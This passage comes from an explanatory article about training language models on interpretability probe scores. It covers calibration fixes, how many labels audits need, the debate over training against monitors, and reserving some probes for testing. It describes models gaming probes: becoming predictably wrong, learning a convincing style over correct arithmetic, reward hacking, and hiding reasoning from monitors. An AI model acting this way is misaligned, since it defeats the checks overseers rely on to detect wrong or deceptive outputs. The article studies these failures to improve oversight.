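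Mixing the question's average accuracy into the target makes the target less noisy but shrinks the differences between responses. Suppose a response has a 90% chance of being right on a question where the average is 50%. With equal weights and eight responses per question, the ideal output is about 0.73 instead of 0.9.

If the loss for a P(IK) head also updates the policy, the policy can lower that loss by becoming predictably wrong, the same loophole as in the Brier penalty. A developer can prevent this by stopping the head's gradient from reaching the policy, or reduce the risk by keeping a reward for correct answers, as Fan and colleagues do.

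### What rescaling can repair

It takes less work to keep the old head and correct only its scale. Temperature scaling replaces the score σ(*z*) with σ(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the weighted sum and *T* is a single number fitted to new labels. If training has tripled every weighted sum, *T* = 3 restores the old scores. Platt scaling fits an added constant as well as a scale, so it can also undo a shift.

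In the opening section's example of six answers, training added 6 to every weighted sum, which made all six sums positive. Temperature scaling therefore leaves every score above 0.5 at any temperature, although half of the answers are wrong. Platt scaling can undo the shift by subtracting 6 from each sum.

Neither method can recover a ranking that training has destroyed. If a probe gives every answer a score of 0.99 and 7% of the answers are right, which is roughly what happened by the end of the second Countdown run, rescaling can at best give every answer 0.07. That calibrates the probe but doesn't help anyone find the right answers. If the ranking has reversed, as it had for the harmfulness probe whose AUROC fell to 0.30, Platt scaling can multiply the weighted sum by a negative number, which raises AUROC to 0.70. A jumbled ranking requires a new probe, linear or nonlinear, and even that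 works only if the activations still carry the information.

The new labels have to come from the answers the score will apply to. If the system shows users the best of 16 drafts, the developer should label the chosen drafts, because a correction fitted to all drafts would leave the chosen drafts' scores too high. A single correction can also hide errors that cancel out, such as scores too high on history and too low on science.

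### How many labels a check needs

To find out whether answers that score about 0.8 are right 80% of the time, a developer has to label a random sample of them. With *n* independent answers and a true accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is widest when accuracy in a bin is *p* = 0.5. Keeping it within 5 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 answers per bin, so a reliability diagram with ten bins needs up to 3,850. If accuracy in a bin is near 90%, about 140 answers are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

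Scoring answers requires no labels, so the developer can score many answers and then label only those in the bins that matter, such as the ones near a threshold. Platt scaling needs fewer labels than checking ten bins separately because it uses all of them to fit two numbers, but its correction will be wrong if the true relation between score and accuracy doesn't follow a logistic curve.

A long factual answer can supply many labels at once. The answers in *Features as Rewards* contained about 65 claims each, so six would supply 385 claims. But the formula assumes independent cases, and mistakes within an answer tend to occur together, so the developer would need to draw the 385 claims from many more answers.

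## Whether probes should be kept out of training

A developer who trains on a probe's score needs new labels to check whether the score is still valid. Some researchers argue that developers should avoid this problem by never training on such scores. The best-known statement of this view is Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train a model only on its final outputs, and never on what an interpretability tool reveals about how the model produced them, because they need that tool to detect misbehavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a similar point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes both passages and agrees with them about today's language models.

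These writers worry mainly about models that hide bad intentions. Applied to a self-knowledge probe, their argument has three premises:

1. A high score is evidence that an answer is right because nothing has selected the model for high scores.
2. Training on the score selects for high scores, whether or not the answers deserve them.
3. After this training, the developer has no equally good probe left.

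They conclude that developers should read the score but never train on it.

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and a probe gives high scores to 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. An answer with a high score then has an 89% chance of being right. If training raises the share of wrong answers with high scores to 80%, that chance falls to 50%, the model's overall accuracy, which the developer already knew without the probe.

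### Probes that stay out of training

Leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it keeps working. Ordinary fine-tuning made many of Duan's safety probes less accurate, even though it didn't use their scores. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning can become less informative even when developers train only on the final output. Developers therefore still have to retest a probe they leave out of training. But a reward based on the probe's score, unlike accidental damage, specifically favours wrong answers that score well.

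The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes his argument that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He thinks experiments should settle the question.

In a reply quoted in the same post, Bronson Schoen says the important thing is to have a detector that training hasn't touched. A model's activations produce its written reasoning, which shapes its output. A developer who trains on outputs can still look for problems in the reasoning or the activations, but one who trains on activations and then sees no bad behaviour has no earlier stage to check. This argument is weaker for self-knowledge, because a developer can also compare the model's answers with facts outside the model.

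In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported a similar approach to written reasoning, recommending that developers prefer not to train a model's reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. A company that wants to follow such a rule can still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. Unclear priorities had apparently caused a similar exposure in the earlier Claude Opus 4. A rule against training on probes would also need safeguards against accidents, since a probe's score can enter training indirectly, for example when somebody uses it to filter data.

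Developers can still learn from a probe's score without rewarding the model for it. A commenter on williawa (2026), *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, suggests watching a detector for reward hacking during training. If the readings rise, the developer finds the tasks on which the model learned to cheat, repairs them, and restarts training from a point before the rise. With a hallucination probe, the developer might find that a batch of examples rewards confident guesses and remove it. The developer is still selecting among training runs, so the probe could miss a problem that arose by chance.

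### What training on the score selects for

The second premise is partly right. In some studies, models came to satisfy a detector while continuing the behaviour it targeted. But selecting for high scores doesn't necessarily make the scores uninformative. In the ideal case described earlier, a probe that starts out calibrated within each prompt stays calibrated.

The pseudonymous writer Williawa gives a less formal reason for optimism. If a model cheats in half of its 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe provides the reward, nearly all of the high-scoring attempts will be honest, so training will mostly reinforce honesty. If honest behaviour and behaviour that confuses the probe are about equally easy to learn, the model should learn honesty much faster, because honesty explains much more of the variation in scores.

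This argument depends on how often the model already succeeds, because a probe that is a good reward on easy questions can be a bad one on hard questions. Suppose a correctness probe gives a high score to every right answer and to one in 16 wrong answers. If 16 of 32 attempts are right, training reinforces those 16 and about 1 wrong answer. If only 1 of the 32 is right, training reinforces that answer and about 2 wrong ones.

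The assumption that both kinds of change are equally easy to learn may also be false. In Countdown, a convincing style was apparently easier to learn than arithmetic. Accuracy barely changed during the first 20 steps of one run, so the reward may have been fairly harmless at first and become harmful as the model's answers changed.

Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards* suggests why hallucinations may be a more favourable case for training with probes. A model may carry information about which claims are false without using it. It may fail to identify whether the user wants facts or fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded it for sounding confident. Its mechanism for checking facts may also have little connection to the one that writes them. In these cases, training has to connect existing information to the output, which may be easier than disguising it. This reasoning does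 not apply if the model lacks the information.

Williawa ranks four designs from most to least risky:

| Design | What the reward or loss can change |
|---|---|
| Attached score | The activations directly, as well as the text |
| Detached score, read from the live policy | The text, with side effects on the activations |
| Detached score, read from a frozen copy | The text that the copy reads |
| Separate systems for beliefs and desires | The desires, but not directly the beliefs that the probe reads |

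Fel and colleagues' experiments support the large gap between the first design and the next two. They are weaker evidence for ranking a frozen copy above a live policy, because the two gave similar results in short runs with a detached score.

Byrnes bases the last design on a theory of the human brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system reads their beliefs. He argues that the system's reward trains their desires, while a separate process trains their beliefs to predict the world. The reward therefore doesn't directly teach people to believe their friend is fine. Language models have no comparable separation, because the same weights store their knowledge and shape their behavior.

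A frozen copy of the reader has part of this design, because the reward can't change the copy's weights. But Byrnes later added that a reward can still reinforce a plan that happens to escape the detector, even if it can't create one directly. A frozen copy has the same weakness, as did Gao and colleagues' reward models.

### Intentional design

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argues for using interpretability during training. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep, an approach he calls intentional design.

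In his example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech. It gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that researchers can label. The effect of the example on feature *k* is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{k,t}\,(f_k \cdot g_t)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *f*<sub>k</sub> the feature's direction, *a*<sub>k,t</sub> how active it is at token *t*, and *g*<sub>t</sub> the gradient with respect to the activations there. In the pirate example, this calculation picks out features for maths and pirate speech, but also others, such as one for encouraging language. For self-knowledge, a developer might want a model to learn a fact from a confidently written example without learning to sound confident about everything.

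McGrath says deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Fel and colleagues saw this when their image classifier began to represent the background in a new direction. McGrath's principle is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent, and he says other algorithms can select what a model learns without causing this. He gives Goodfire's hallucination work as an early example of the principle.

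That work is encouraging evidence for using probes as rewards, but it doesn't test the more ambitious proposal, because nobody selected parts of a gradient. The proposal also depends on tools that identify everything important in an update. If a sparse autoencoder misses part of what the model would learn from an example, the developer can't choose to reject that part.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes Schoen, who expects companies to adopt any technique that improves their models unless someone has already shown it damages monitoring. He thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replies that the necessary tests are a high priority and that outside researchers could easily run them. He adds that evidence of damage wouldn't settle the question, because the damaged tool might not have been very useful. McGrath himself says that proposals for keeping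 interpretability trustworthy are still hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone applies them to a leading company's largest models.

### Reserving some probes for testing

A compromise between these positions is for developers to train on some probes and reserve others for testing. This challenges the third premise, that no good probe is left. McGrath suggests dividing the tools by how much compute they need. A tool used in training has to run at every step, so it must need little compute, whereas a final test can take much longer. He would keep compute-heavy tools, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the final test.

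A reserved probe is useful only if it catches errors that the training probe misses. Suppose each of two probes misses 20% of wrong answers, and training eventually leaves only the kinds of wrong answer that the first probe misses. If *m* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two probes' misses, the second probe will miss a share

$$m + \rho\,(1-m)$$

of the errors that remain. The next table shows what happens at three levels of correlation.

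| Correlation between misses | Errors the reserved probe catches before training | Errors it catches after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 8% |

An ordinary test before training gives the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to count how many of the first probe's missed errors the second probe catches. If 30% of answers are wrong, these missed errors make up 6% of all answers, so finding 100 of them in a random sample takes about 1,700 labelled answers. Even then, training may produce new kinds of error on which the two probes agree more often.

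Probes that read different layers can still share errors if they learned from the same labels. In *Features as Rewards*, for example, the labels came from Gemini, so another probe fitted to them would probably repeat any mistakes Gemini made. A reserved probe should therefore have labels from another source, such as human experts, and preferably examples from different tasks. A deeper limit, McGrath notes, is that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent information. If training moves information into a form that violates this assumption, several of these tools could fail together.

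Developers can also fit a new probe after training. Nanda expects this to work if the training used a frozen probe, but worries that refitting the probe every 100 steps or so during training could produce a model that no probe can read easily. The evidence is mixed. New linear probes still worked after the harmfulness training with updated probes but failed in Fel and colleagues' toy network. Refitting a self-knowledge probe also requires new labels.

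Probes kept out of training can also become less reliable. If a developer adjusts the training and tries again whenever a reserved probe gives a bad result, the final model has been partly selected to do well on that probe. This selection is much weaker than a reward at every step, but after enough attempts the developer will need another test.

### Checking self-knowledge against facts

The argument for keeping probes out of training is weaker for self-knowledge than for hidden intent, because a developer can detect a spoiled correctness probe by checking a sample of answers. If training spoils a deception probe, a low score may look like success, and the developer may have no independent way to tell whether it is.

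Auditing a probe takes few labels when the damage is large. At the end of the first Countdown run, the average score was 0.99, but only about a quarter of the answers were right. In a random sample of 20, the developer would expect about 5 right answers, compared with nearly 20 if the scores were accurate. With 100 independent answers, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect moderate overconfidence. Checking 1,000 repairs in the main *Features as Rewards* run would have covered less than 0.01% of the roughly 12 million attempts. A probe can therefore save most of the cost of fact-checking even if the developer regularly audits it.

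The audit should measure ranking as well as average accuracy, and it should include questions the model declined to answer. If a reward makes a model too cautious, the answers it does give may all be right. To find out whether it could have answered the questions it declined, the developer has to make it attempt them.

Checking an answer against known facts can show that it is wrong, but not whether the model had the right information and failed to use it. Some claims are also too obscure for anyone to check, and users need a reliable probe most for these. Auditing a probe on well-documented facts doesn't guarantee that it still works on the obscure ones.

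Training on a self-knowledge probe could also damage other monitors. The activations that indicate an unsupported claim may overlap with those that indicate deception, so changing one set could change the other. Fact-checking the model's claims would show whether the self-knowledge probe still worked, but not whether a deception probe did.

This risk matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into monitors that read activations. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors in production, but in December 2026 the team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

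Current monitors are unreliable, which is a reason to be careful about using similar ones as rewards, since a model could learn to exploit their errors. A developer also can't count on current monitors to catch what a damaged probe misses. Before training on a hallucination probe, the developer could fit separate probes for deception and other properties that are hard to check, then test them on both the trained model and a matched control run.
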